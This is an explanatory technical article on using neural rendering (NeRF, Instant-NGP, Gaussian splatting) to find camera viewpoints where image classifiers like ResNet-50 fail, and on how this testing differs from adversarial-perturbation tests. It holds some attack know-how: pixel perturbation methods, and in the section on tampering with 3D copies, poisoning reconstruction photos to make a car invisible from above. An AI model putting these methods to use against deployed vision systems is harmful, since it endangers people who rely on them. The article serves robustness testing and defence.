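# Neural rendering for finding viewpoints at which object classifiers fail

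## What a viewpoint failure is and how it came to be tested

An image classifier is a program that names the object in a picture. A viewpoint failure occurs when the classifier names an object correctly from one camera position but wrongly from another, although a person would recognise it in both pictures. Researchers have looked for such failures in photographs and in computer-drawn models. More recently they have used neural rendering, a family of methods that learn from photographs of an object how to produce images of it from new viewpoints.

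In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) tested the classifier ResNet-50 on photographs of an outdoor street sign, without altering the sign or editing the pictures. The classifier labelled a photograph from an ordinary angle "street sign" with 99.55% confidence. It labelled a photograph from another position "cinema" with 58.45% confidence, and three more from roughly the same position "gas pump", "unicycle" and "flagpole".

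ResNet-50, a fifty-layer neural network from 2016, has long been a standard test subject. It learned its labels from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. For a new picture, the network computes a score for every category, and a function called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The network's answer is the category with the largest percentage, and that percentage is its confidence. The 1,000 categories are the only possible answers, so the percentages add up to 100 even for a picture unlike anything in the training set, and a confidence of 58.45% for "cinema" does not mean that 58 in 100 such pictures show a cinema.

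The training photographs partly explain the error. Large image collections draw on pictures that people have chosen to share online, which rarely include views such as the underside of a chair. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) argues that these pictures mostly show objects in stereotypical positions and against typical backgrounds.

Six numbers describe a viewpoint. Three are rotations (yaw, pitch and roll), which move the camera around, above or below the object and tilt the picture. The other three are translations (left or right, up or down, nearer or farther). A tester can also keep the camera still and turn the object, which gives the same picture except for the lighting and background. Researchers who do this usually refer to the object's "pose".

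### Average accuracy, worst-case accuracy and attack success rate

Write $R(v)$ for the picture of an object from viewpoint $v$, $f$ for the classifier and $y$ for the right label. Average accuracy is the share of correct answers when viewpoints turn up with some given frequency $q$:

$$\text{average accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim q}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(R(v)) = y\}\big]$$

The bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Worst-case accuracy replaces the average with the minimum over all permitted viewpoints $V$:

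$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \min_{v \in V} \mathbf{1}\{f(R(v)) = y\}$$

For a single object this is either 1 or 0, and over many objects it is the share with no failing view.

Suppose a tester photographs a mug from ten viewpoints, and the classifier is right on views 1 to 8 and wrong on views 9 and 10. Average accuracy is 80%, and worst-case accuracy is zero. The attack success rate is the share of tested views that the classifier gets wrong, so it depends on which views the tester counts. Over all ten views it is 20%. If a search for bad views returns views 8, 9 and 10, it is 67%, and if the search returns only view 10, it is 100%. Dong and colleagues report the rate both over many views drawn from the region their search found and over the one worst view per object, so a figure of 90%, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing which set of views it covers.

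Average and worst-case accuracy can also rank classifiers differently. Suppose two classifiers are tested on ten objects with ten views each. One misclassifies a single view of every object, and the other misclassifies only the ten views of one object. Both have an average accuracy of 90%, but the first has a worst-case accuracy of 0% and the second 90%. Worst-case accuracy matters to anyone who needs to know whether a camera on a moving vehicle will at some point misread an object. It is harder to measure because a tester can only try so many views. One misclassified view is enough to show that a classifier fails on an object, but when a search finds none, a better search might still have found one.

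### Photographs with varied poses

The most direct remedy for stereotyped photographs is to collect less stereotyped ones. Barbu and colleagues paid crowd workers to photograph household objects at home. Each worker's phone showed the camera image with a box drawn over it. The box had marked faces and was turned to the required orientation, and the worker lined the object up with it. The instructions randomly combined one of 50 object rotations, one of three camera angles (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of four kinds of room. The team kept 50,000 of the 95,824 pictures, covering 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

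On the shared categories, six well-known networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's pictures. ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, was right 29% of the time. Seven human annotators reached about 95% in a preliminary check. Viewpoint accounts for only part of the drop, because the rooms and objects were also unusual. Accuracy differed between the easiest and hardest settings by 20 points for the object's rotation, 15 for the camera angle and 15 for the background.

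Scores on ObjectNet are now much higher. The largest model in *Perception Encoder* (2025), a vision-language model trained on images and text together, classifies a picture by matching it to written labels. It reaches 88.2% on the 113 shared categories and 79.0% on all 313. The comparison with ResNet-152 is rough because the two models were trained on very different data, but the 2019 figures no longer represent the state of the art.

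These figures are all averages, however, and ObjectNet's design doesn't allow anything more specific. Fifty rotations, three angles and four rooms make 600 combinations, but ObjectNet has only about 160 pictures per category, so at least 440 combinations are missing for a typical category. A tester who finds a suspicious picture of a chair also can't get a picture of the same chair turned ten degrees further, because the chair is in a stranger's home.

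### Searches over computer models

A search requires viewing the same object repeatedly, choosing each new viewpoint based on the last result, and three-dimensional computer models make this possible. In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) placed a graphics program in front of the classifier, so that the input became a description of a scene instead of a picture. In the experiments relevant to viewpoint, they rendered shapes from the public library ShapeNet and varied 14 numbers: three each for the object's rotation, position and colour, and five for the lighting. Their graphics program, Blender, could not calculate which direction to change a number to lower the classifier's score for the right label. They estimated the direction by rendering the scene twice, with the number slightly raised and slightly lowered, and comparing the two scores.

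From 102 correctly classified renders, this search produced an error in 14 cases for AlexNet, an eight-layer network, and in 6 for the larger ResNet-34. When the search could alter pixels directly, it succeeded in 99 and 102 cases respectively. The search penalized visible change because the goal was an alteration too small for a person to notice. The results therefore apply only to slight changes to an object, and don't show how the classifiers perform when the camera moves behind it.

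Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019) dropped the restriction in *Strike (with) a Pose*. They bought about 100 detailed 3D models and kept the 30 that looked most realistic and that Inception-v3, the Google classifier they were testing, recognised from ordinary angles. Twenty were vehicles, and the rest were other objects found in streets, such as a traffic light and an umbrella. Inception-v3 was right 83.23% of the time on 36 ordinary views of each object, compared with 77.45% on ImageNet photographs, so the artificial look of the renders did not by itself prevent recognition.

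The team then drew poses at random, allowing any rotation and a wide range of distances but keeping the object's centre within the frame. They rendered a million pictures of each object under each of three lighting settings, against a plain grey background. For the median object, Inception-v3 classified 3.09% of the pictures correctly, hence the often-quoted figure that such networks misclassify 97% of poses. Accuracy varied widely between objects and was 0.29% for the jeep, 3.48% for the school bus and 49.88% for the umbrella. When the team started from correctly classified poses and changed one pose parameter at a time, they typically found an error within 8 to 10 degrees of rotation. Three models of footballs, which look much the same from every side, had error rates of only 4% or 5%.

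The 97% figure depends on the range of poses tested as much as on the network. Correct answers clustered at positions close to the camera, so some of the errors involve objects that were small in the picture rather than at strange angles. Alcorn and colleagues call the task of labelling an arbitrary pose "ill-posed", and a person might well fail on some of the three million pictures too. Errors on those pictures are not viewpoint failures by the definition at the start of this section.

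In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed 24 people rendered objects and asked them to choose between two labels for each. With unlimited time, people were right on 98.9% of the rotated objects. The best of five vision-only networks was right on 70.1%, where guessing gives 50%. The team had chosen nearly half of the rotated poses because another network failed on them, which somewhat favoured the humans. On the other half, the best vision-only network reached 82%. Choosing between two labels is also easier than choosing among a thousand. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that people can recognise objects in unusual poses.

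### Do the failures carry over to other models, and does training remove them?

Alcorn and colleagues tested other networks on 1,350 poses per object that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. But AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so the selected poses were barely harder for it than random ones.

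The test with YOLOv3 is more informative because it has a comparison group. YOLOv3 is an object detector, a program that both locates and names the objects in a picture, and it was trained on a different dataset, MS COCO. Thirteen of the 30 objects belonged to categories it was trained on and recognised well. The supplement to *Strike (with) a Pose* reports that its accuracy was 81.03% on poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and 24.5% on those it had misclassified. Poses that are hard for one model do tend to be hard for another with a different design and different training data.

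Training a network on difficult poses of an object apparently helps it recognize that object in new poses, but teaches it little about other objects of the same kind. The team added 30 new categories to ImageNet, one per object, each with 1,300 misclassified renders, and trained an AlexNet on the enlarged set. The median error fell from 99.67% to 6.7% on new random poses of the same 30 objects, but only from 99.81% to 89.2% on seven other objects of the same kinds that were not used in training.

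The experiment tested the idea under unfavorable conditions. Alcorn and colleagues suggest that the network could have used the grey background to distinguish the added pictures from the original ones, and then needed only superficial features to tell the 30 objects apart. They thought many more objects might help, but no large public set of sufficiently realistic 3D models existed at the time.

Training on larger collections of ordinary photographs did help. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 newer networks on 17 objects rotated about one axis at a time. Accuracy was on average 29.5 percentage points lower than on upright objects, and 14.5 points lower for the best network, which was trained on 300 million images. This test was milder than one using random poses at every distance. When they combined rotations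 about all three axes with changes in size, the best network was right 75% of the time. Among the vision-language models that Ollikka and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7% on rotated objects, close to the human figure, while the scores of GPT-4 and Claude versions from the same period dropped markedly. The 97% failure rate was measured on Inception-v3 over one very wide range of poses, so it does not indicate how often current models fail.

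### From a bought model to a copy of the real thing

Even with better classifiers, all of these searches rely on 3D models that are built by hand and don't represent any particular real object. If a tester wants to know whether a classifier will misclassify the forklift in a certain warehouse, a test with a bought model shows only how the classifier handles some other forklift, with paint and wear that an artist imagined.

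Alcorn and colleagues checked their renders against real images. They collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had misclassified and turned their 3D models by hand to match. When the photograph looked unlike ImageNet's pictures, the network also misclassified 98.3% of the matching renders. They also filmed four everyday objects, including a street sign and an umbrella, and found misclassified frames in the videos. Both checks show that viewpoints that cause misclassification exist in the real world, but neither took a viewpoint found by a search and tested it on the real version of the object searched.

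Neural rendering made it possible to search for such viewpoints in a copy of an object and then test them on the object itself. Dong and colleagues photograph a real object from many sides and train a neural radiance field (NeRF), a learned function that gives colour and density at each point in space, to reproduce the photographs. They search this copy for viewpoints that cause errors, then photograph the real object from the viewpoint they found. They obtained the "cinema" picture of the street sign this way. ResNet-50 had labelled the render from the worst viewpoint "mailbox", with 18.84% confidence, so it misclassified both the render and the real sign but gave them different wrong labels.

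## How a viewpoint test differs from a test with adversarial perturbations

ViewFool looks for camera positions at which a classifier makes mistakes. Most research on worst-case errors has instead looked for adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image's pixels computed to make a model misclassify it. Many published classifiers come with a score for resisting these perturbations, but the evidence suggests that a good score doesn't mean a classifier also handles unusual camera angles well.

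### The two problems side by side

Both tests maximise a loss $L$, a number that grows as the classifier gives the right label less confidence. With a perturbation, the tester keeps the picture $x$ and looks for the most harmful change $\delta$ to its pixels:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

With a viewpoint, the tester keeps the object and looks for the most harmful camera position $v$:

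$$\max_{v_{\min} \le v \le v_{\max}} L\big(f(R(v)),\, y\big)$$

The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) mostly sets the limit $\varepsilon$ at 4/255, so each value can change by at most four steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

A standard input picture has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, so the perturbation $\delta$ consists of 150,528 free numbers, while the viewpoint $v$ consists of six. Suppose a classifier's score for the right label is a weighted sum of the pixel values, where each weight is either $w$ or $-w$. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can change every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score. The score then falls by $150{,}528 \times \varepsilon \times w$, which is about $2{,}361w$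 for $\varepsilon = 4/255$ on a colour scale from 0 to 1. If the direction of each change is random, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by only about $6w$. Real networks are more complicated, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes the same accumulation of tiny changes over many dimensions. Six camera numbers are too few for this accumulation, so a view that causes an error usually looks plainly different from the ordinary one.

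### Gradients against queries

The calculation also shows why perturbation tests rely on gradients. Random noise within the limit does little harm, so the tester needs to know which way to push each value. One backward pass through the network gives all 150,528 directions. The standard method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps in the harmful direction and pulls the picture back inside the limit after each one. Other attacks only query the model, but they need many queries to make up for the missing gradient.

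A gradient with respect to the camera also exists, but Dong and colleagues found it impractical to compute because a single 400 × 400 render would have required more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. Instead, they render 50 sampled viewpoints and use the classifier's losses to decide where to sample next. They run 100 rounds, or 5,000 queries per object. The method needs only the classifier's output scores, so a tester can test a model without access to its internals.

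Gradients might not have helped much even if they had taken less computation. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated ImageNet pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width or height, so the search had only three parameters. A ResNet-50 that classified 75.96% of the unaltered pictures correctly still scored 63.12% after 200 gradient steps per picture. Picking the worst of ten random tries lowered the score to 47.83%, and trying all 775 combinations on a grid lowered it to 31.42%. The gradient search got stuck on the many low peaks in the loss. A tester who uses a gradient tool from perturbation testing to search camera angles could therefore get a reassuring score and miss most of the failures.

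### What the bounds guarantee about human recognition

A small enough $\varepsilon$ guarantees that a person sees practically the same picture, so the correct label doesn't change and nobody has to check it. But Engstrom and colleagues point out that a slight rotation also looks the same to a person, even though it changes many pixel values by far more than $\varepsilon$, and a perturbation test leaves out all such pictures.

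Unlike bounds on the size of a perturbation, bounds on the camera don't guarantee that people can still recognise the object. Dong and colleagues chose theirs to keep objects recognisable, but they used one set of ranges for all 100 objects in their main experiment, and a range that suits a chair may include the edge-on view of a plate. Recognition also depends on how long a person looks. Ollikka and colleagues found that people recognised nearly all rotated objects without a time limit, but accuracy was 88.4% when the picture was shown for 150 milliseconds and 69.8% at 40 milliseconds, compared with 98.0% and 90.2% for upright objects. A viewpoint test therefore needs people to look at the failing views, and the tester has to decide how much time they get.

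### Training against perturbations does not help with viewpoints

If the two weaknesses had the same cause, reducing one should reduce the other. The usual defence against perturbations is adversarial training, which computes a harmful perturbation for each training picture and trains the network to label the altered picture correctly. Dong and colleagues tested three adversarially trained ResNet-50s, with perturbation limits of 1, 3 and 5 (on a different scale from the 4/255 above), on ImageNet-V, a set of 10,000 renders from viewpoints that ViewFool had found. They also tested networks trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, two ways of distorting training pictures that help against blur, noise and bad weather. None of the 40 classifiers in the comparison, including these, reached 50% accuracy, while most scored 70% to 80% on ordinary views. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition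 via Adversarial Training* (2023) also reports poor results for both kinds of training, on a set ten times as large.

Liu and colleagues give exact figures for networks of the same design with and without adversarial training. The last column shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard and demanding set of perturbation attacks.

| Network | ImageNet, normal → adversarial training | ImageNet-V, normal → adversarial training | Under AutoAttack, adversarial training |
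|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% → 66.1% | 12.5% → 7.5% | 34.1% |
| ViT-B | 75.8% → 73.4% | 13.3% → 9.4% | 49.7% |
| Swin-B | 83.4% → 76.8% | 20.2% → 11.8% | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% → 78.1% | 22.0% → 12.8% | 60.1% |

Adversarial training made all four networks less accurate on difficult views. It also lowered their accuracy on ordinary pictures, but not by enough to explain the whole drop. The networks lost between 3% and 13% of their accuracy on ImageNet and between 29% and 42% on ImageNet-V. The viewpoints should even have favoured the adversarially trained ResNet-50, because ViewFool had selected them to make a normally trained ResNet-50 fail.

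Liu and colleagues did not test the same objects from ordinary viewpoints, so the rendered look or the plain white backgrounds may have caused part of the drop. Their ImageNet-V scores are also lower than those of Dong and colleagues (26.4% against 47.4% for the network Swin-L), so scores can be compared reliably only within one paper.

Adversarially trained networks did better on some other unusual pictures. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, cartoons and other artistic versions of objects, adversarial training raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 35.4% to 40.3%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that such networks rely more on shape and less on surface texture. Relying on shape would help with a cartoon of a bus, which keeps the familiar outline, but not with a bus seen from above.

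Theory also suggests that robustness to small changes in pixel values conflicts with robustness to shifts and rotations. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) studies a toy task with one strong clue at a known place in a grid and many faint clues elsewhere. Small changes to every value can reverse the faint clues, so a classifier that resists them must rely on the strong one. A small shift or rotation moves the strong clue to one of, say, 49 places, where the classifier can't distinguish it from the faint ones. The two kinds of robustness are then nearly incompatible. The proof covers only this task, and the results of Engstrom and colleagues on real networks are milder. Adversarial training raised accuracy against the worst rotation and shift from 2.80% to 6.02% on small photographs, but lowered it from 26.02% to 1.20% on handwritten digits.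 They conclude that the two are "largely orthogonal", meaning that progress on one is little evidence of progress on the other.

Resistance to perturbations also does not mean that a network sorts pictures as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures, on each of which two of four adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers matched individual people's choices about half the time, but the average had to be 50% because exactly one classifier in each disagreeing pair agrees with any given answer. Better evidence comes from 17 other adversarially trained models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

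### Flat changes to a picture and movements of a camera

Rotating, shifting, scaling and cropping a picture lie between the two tests. They change many pixels a lot, but they need no 3D copy of the object. Dong and colleagues call them a subset of viewpoint changes, which is mostly correct geometrically. When a camera turns about its line of sight, the picture rotates. When it slides sideways by a distance $d$, a point of the object at depth $Z$ moves across the picture in proportion to $d/Z$. If the object is shallow compared with its distance from the camera, all its points move by nearly the same amount, so the object simply shifts in the picture. Moving the camera closer enlarges the object, and crops it if part of it leaves the frame.

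The reverse doesn't hold. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) writes all the flat changes as one formula:

$$\begin{bmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} u \\ v \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} e \\ g \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $(u,v)$ is a pixel's original position in the image and $(u',v')$ is its new position. The formula also has six free parameters, but the new position depends only on the original one. When a camera moves around an object, the new position also depends on depth, which a photograph does not record. The movement also brings into view surfaces that the photograph did not show, such as the underside of a chair, which stretching a picture of its front cannot produce.

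Dong and colleagues tested how often flat changes to the image, such as tilting and cropping, are enough to make a classifier fail. They fixed the two angles that move the camera around and over the object and let ViewFool vary only the tilt and the three translations. ResNet-50 misclassified 76.93% of the views sampled from the region this search found, compared with 88.79% when all six parameters could vary. At the single worst view of each object, the rates were 85% and 98%. Both sets of results include objects that ResNet-50 would have misclassified anyway, since it got about 19% of ordinary views wrong, and the fixed camera direction may have been awkward for some objects. Still, flat changes alone caused most of the failures. They make a sensible first test because they only require tilting and cropping ordinary photographs, without neural rendering.

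### Does it matter more that viewpoint failures occur naturally?

Dong and colleagues argue that viewpoint changes deserve attention because they are "arguably more natural and prevalent" than adversarial perturbations. Random changes to an image tend to cancel out, so a harmful perturbation hardly ever arises by chance. Someone with a motive and access to the image has to create it, whereas a camera can reach a bad viewpoint just by moving.

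In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) computed surface patterns for 3D objects that mislead a classifier from many viewpoints. Such an attack has to work despite changes in viewpoint, whereas in ViewFool the change of viewpoint causes the error. The survey *RenderBender* by Hull, Wang and colleagues (2024) covers 24 papers on attacks of this general kind, of which 15 describe attacks that alter an object's texture and 5 describe attacks that alter its pose.

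A search for the worst view returns that view however rare it is, which is an obvious objection to the argument from naturalness. Engstrom and colleagues' results for two-dimensional rotations and shifts of ImageNet pictures give this objection some support. Accuracy was 63.39% for one random combination of rotation and shift, compared with 31.42% for the worst one. For most pictures, only a small share of the combinations caused an error, though for a sizeable minority the share was a fifth or more.

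Other results suggest that bad views are common. ResNet-50 misclassified 53.98% of the viewpoints that Dong and colleagues drew at random from their permitted range, but that range includes steep and tilted views that few cameras have. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) trained and tested networks on renders from the same range of camera positions, so that no test view was unusual for the network. Starting from a correctly classified view, their search found an error close by in 71% of cases, after changing the camera position by an average of 1.83%. This shows that failures aren't confined to unusual views. However, the classifiers were not strong (a standard ResNet was right on about 75% of new views), and the nearby errors may occupy only a small part of the space.

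Viewpoint failures need no attacker because the viewpoints occur naturally, but how often they happen depends on where the camera goes. For a robot or a vehicle whose pictures nobody can tamper with, the viewpoint test is the relevant one, and a high score under AutoAttack does not matter. The perturbation test is more important for a service that classifies pictures uploaded by strangers, some of whom want to deceive it. A system exposed to both risks needs both tests, and preferably a combined one, because Engstrom and colleagues found that the losses in accuracy roughly added up when they added perturbations to rotated and shifted pictures.

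### Tampering with the 3D copy

An attacker can also corrupt a viewpoint test by tampering with the 3D model or the photographs used to build it. In *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) altered some of the images used to build a 3D model of a car, so that the car looked normal from the ground but like a stretch of road from above. An object detector missed the car in 78 of 80 overhead views. In *AdvSplat*, Qiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) show that changes to the input photographs too small to notice can ruin a reconstruction, although they aimed to degrade picture quality rather than cause a particular wrong label. A tester who downloads a 3D model, or the photographs to build one, may therefore record planted failures that the real object doesn't have. Photographing the object oneself avoids most of this risk. With third-party material, the tester should at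 least look at the renders from every side and compare the failing ones with real photographs before blaming the classifier.

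## Building a digital copy of the object that can be rendered from any angle

To copy an object, a tester photographs it from many sides, works out the camera's position for each photo, and fits a 3D representation to the photos. Mistakes in any of these steps carry over into the renders that the classifier labels.

### Taking the photographs

Dong and colleagues took 100 photographs of each real object with a handheld phone, at 1600 × 900 pixels. They put white paper under eight of the objects to simplify the background, and left it out for four others, including the street sign, to make the test more realistic. They also built copies from ten clips in Objectron, a public collection of videos filmed around everyday objects. Other people's footage is enough to build and search a copy, but a tester who doesn't have the object can't photograph it from the viewpoints the search finds.

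In *NeRF*, Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) introduced neural radiance fields and tested how many pictures they need. They measured fidelity by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels (dB), where a gain of 6 dB roughly halves the typical pixel error. The average PSNR over eight computer-drawn objects was 31.0 dB with 100 pictures, 29.8 dB with 50 and 27.8 dB with 25. Going from 100 pictures to 25 lowered the score by about 2 dB for a chair, but by almost 6 dB for a potted fig with many thin leaves.

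The positions of the cameras matter as much as their number. For the 100 purchased 3D models in their main experiment, Dong and colleagues trained each copy only on views from the upper hemisphere. Some of the worst views their search found show objects that look flipped over, which suggests the search reached undersides that no training picture covered. A tester should choose the range of views to search before taking the photographs, and then photograph the whole range.

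### Recovering the camera positions

A phone doesn't record its position accurately enough for this purpose, so Dong and colleagues estimated the positions from the photographs with a program called COLMAP. *Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis* (Meza, Oswald and Sattler, 2026) describes how such programs work. COLMAP first picks out distinctive points in each photograph, by default up to 8,192, and looks for the same points in other photographs. It uses the matches between two photographs to determine how one camera was placed relative to the other. It starts with a small set of photographs, adds the rest step by step, and locates each matched point in space where the lines of sight from different cameras meet. Between additions, it repeatedly adjusts all cameras and points together, a procedure called bundle adjustment, so that the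 points' calculated positions match where they appear in the photographs as closely as possible.

COLMAP's reconstruction has no absolute scale, because a toy car and a real one can produce the same set of pictures. Anyone who wants camera distances in metres has to measure something in the scene. COLMAP also needs visible detail to match between pictures. A plain, glossy object offers little, and the white paper that simplifies the copy also removes background detail that COLMAP could have matched.

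Newer neural networks estimate all the cameras in one pass and take seconds instead of minutes, but they are less precise. On 25 scenes with accurately measured cameras, Meza and colleagues found that COLMAP placed 77% of the cameras within 1 degree and 5 centimetres of the truth, in about 88 seconds per scene. The best of the networks, VGGT-Ω, placed 55% that accurately in 2 seconds. On nine indoor and outdoor scenes, copies built on COLMAP's cameras averaged 27.7 dB, while those built on VGGT-Ω's cameras averaged 21.7 dB, which means their typical pixel error was twice as large.

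The two approaches work best together. When Meza and colleagues refined the network's estimate with point matching and bundle adjustment, the average over the same nine scenes rose to 28.1 dB, and recovering the cameras took about 6 minutes, compared with 14 for COLMAP. The scenes were whole rooms and gardens, so the times for a single object on a table may differ.

### How a radiance field produces a picture

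The network in a neural radiance field takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. Density is close to zero in empty air and high inside solid matter. To render a picture, the program sends a ray from the camera through each pixel, evaluates the network at points along the ray, and adds up the colours:

$$\hat{C}(\mathbf{r}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i\,\big(1 - e^{-\sigma_i \delta_i}\big)\,\mathbf{c}_i, \qquad T_i = \exp\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \sigma_j \delta_j\Big)$$

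Here $\hat{C}(\mathbf{r})$ is the colour of the pixel that ray $\mathbf{r}$ passes through, and $N$ is the number of sample points along the ray, numbered outwards from the camera. At point $i$ the network gives a density $\sigma_i$ and a colour $\mathbf{c}_i$, made up of red, green and blue values between 0 and 1. The distance from point $i$ to the next point is $\delta_i$. The term $1 - e^{-\sigma_i \delta_i}$ is the opacity of that stretch, from 0 for clear air to almost 1 for solid matter. $T_i$ is the share of the ray that reaches point $i$ unblocked.

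Suppose a ray has three sample points spaced 0.1 units apart. The first lies in a faint white haze, the second on a red surface and the third on something blue behind it.

| Point | Density $\sigma_i$ | Colour $\mathbf{c}_i$ | Opacity | $T_i$ | Weight (opacity × $T_i$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (1.0, 1.0, 1.0) | $1 - e^{-0.2} = 0.181$ | 1 | 0.181 |
| 2 | 15 | (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | $1 - e^{-1.5} = 0.777$ | $e^{-0.2} = 0.819$ | 0.636 |
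| 3 | 30 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | $1 - e^{-3} = 0.950$ | $e^{-1.7} = 0.183$ | 0.174 |

The red value of the pixel is 0.181 × 1.0 + 0.636 × 0.9 + 0.174 × 0.1 = 0.77. The same calculation gives 0.26 for green and 0.38 for blue, so the pixel is a pinkish red. The weights add up to 0.99, and the remaining 0.01 is the share of the ray that passes through all three points. The third point has the highest density but contributes least, because the red surface hides most of it.

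Training starts from a network with random settings. At each step, the program renders rays whose true colours are known from the photographs, squares the differences between the rendered and true colours, and adjusts the network to make them smaller. Mildenhall and colleagues used 4,096 rays per step and between 100,000 and 300,000 steps. If the photographs cover different sides of the object, the network can learn its shape without being given it, because only a density in roughly the right places will reproduce them all.

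Two design choices affect a viewpoint test. Density depends on position alone, but colour may also depend on the viewing direction, so a highlight can move across a shiny surface as the camera moves. When Mildenhall and colleagues made colour independent of direction, the average fell from 31.0 to 27.7 dB. They also found that a network fed with plain coordinates produces blurred results, so they replaced each coordinate $p$ with the waves $\sin(2^k \pi p)$ and $\cos(2^k \pi p)$ for $k$ from 0 to 9, which let the network separate points that lie close together. Without the waves, the average was 28.8 dB.

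### Why the gradient needed 300 gigabytes

The rendering sum is differentiable because it contains only multiplications, additions and exponentials, and the network is differentiable too. In principle, one can therefore calculate how each pixel changes when the camera moves slightly, and from that how the classifier's loss changes.

The obstacle is memory. Dong and colleagues reported needing 300 gigabytes, but their graphics card has 24. Most of the 300 gigabytes goes to storing the network's intermediate results. A 400 × 400 picture has 160,000 rays, so with 128 points on each ray the network runs 20.5 million times. To calculate a gradient, the computer has to keep the intermediate results of every run until it works backwards through them. A network of the size that Mildenhall and colleagues used produces 2,432 intermediate numbers per run, which at four bytes each comes to about 200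 gigabytes over all the runs. The encoded coordinates and other temporary values plausibly make up the rest.

Training avoids the problem because its loss is a sum over separate rays, which can be processed a few thousand at a time, whereas the classifier's loss depends on all the pixels together. The program could still work in batches, though this takes extra rendering time. It would render the whole picture once without storing the intermediate results, compute how the classifier's loss depends on each pixel, and then render the rays again in small batches, passing the gradient back through one batch at a time. This works because each pixel depends only on its own ray. The 300 gigabytes are therefore an obstacle to the most direct method on 2022 hardware, but they do not show that computing gradients is infeasible.

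### Faster ways to build and render the copy

The original method is slow. In Mildenhall and colleagues' work, training took one to two days per scene, and rendering took about 30 seconds per picture. Dong and colleagues trained each copy in about 6.5 hours on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, but 100 objects would still take 27 days of computing. At 30 seconds per picture, the 5,000 renders in one ViewFool search would take almost 42 hours.

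Müller, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Instant Neural Graphics Primitives with a Multiresolution Hash Encoding*, cut the training time to minutes or less. Their method, usually called Instant-NGP, stores most of the learned information in tables instead of in the network. It lays 16 grids over the space around the object, from coarse to fine. For a given point, it finds the surrounding cell in each grid, looks up two learned numbers for each of the cell's eight corners, and blends them according to the point's position in the cell. The 32 blended numbers then go into a network far smaller than the original.

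A grid with 2,048 cells per side has more than 8 billion corners, too many to store. Each table therefore has a fixed number of entries $T$, at most about 17 million, and for the finer grids a hash function assigns corners to entries:

$$h(\mathbf{x}) = \big(x_1 \pi_1 \oplus x_2 \pi_2 \oplus x_3 \pi_3\big) \bmod T$$

The $x$ values are the corner's whole-number coordinates, $\pi_1$ is 1, $\pi_2$ and $\pi_3$ are fixed large prime numbers, and $\oplus$ combines numbers bit by bit. Many corners share an entry, but most corners lie in empty space, which limits the harm. In one example grid, only 2.6% of the cells touched a visible surface. When a surface point and an empty point share an entry, the surface point affects the picture far more, so training fits the entry mainly to the surface point.

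On the same eight objects that Mildenhall and colleagues had used, Instant-NGP reached 31.4 dB after 15 seconds on an RTX 3090 and 33.2 dB after five minutes, compared with 31.0 dB for the original. It can render high-definition pictures at 60 frames per second, so 5,000 renders take under a minute and a half. Leftover conflicts in the tables can give surfaces a slight grain. Instant-NGP also reproduces complicated reflections less accurately than a slower method, scoring 29.8 dB against 32.7 dB on a scene of shiny materials. Müller and colleagues attribute this to the small size of its network.

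3D Gaussian splatting does without a network. It represents the object as a large number of soft-edged ellipsoids, called Gaussians, each with a position, a size along three axes, a rotation, an opacity and a colour that can vary with direction. To render a picture, the program projects the ellipsoids onto the image and blends those that cover a pixel from front to back:

$$C = \sum_{i} \alpha_i\,\mathbf{c}_i \prod_{j<i} (1 - \alpha_j)$$

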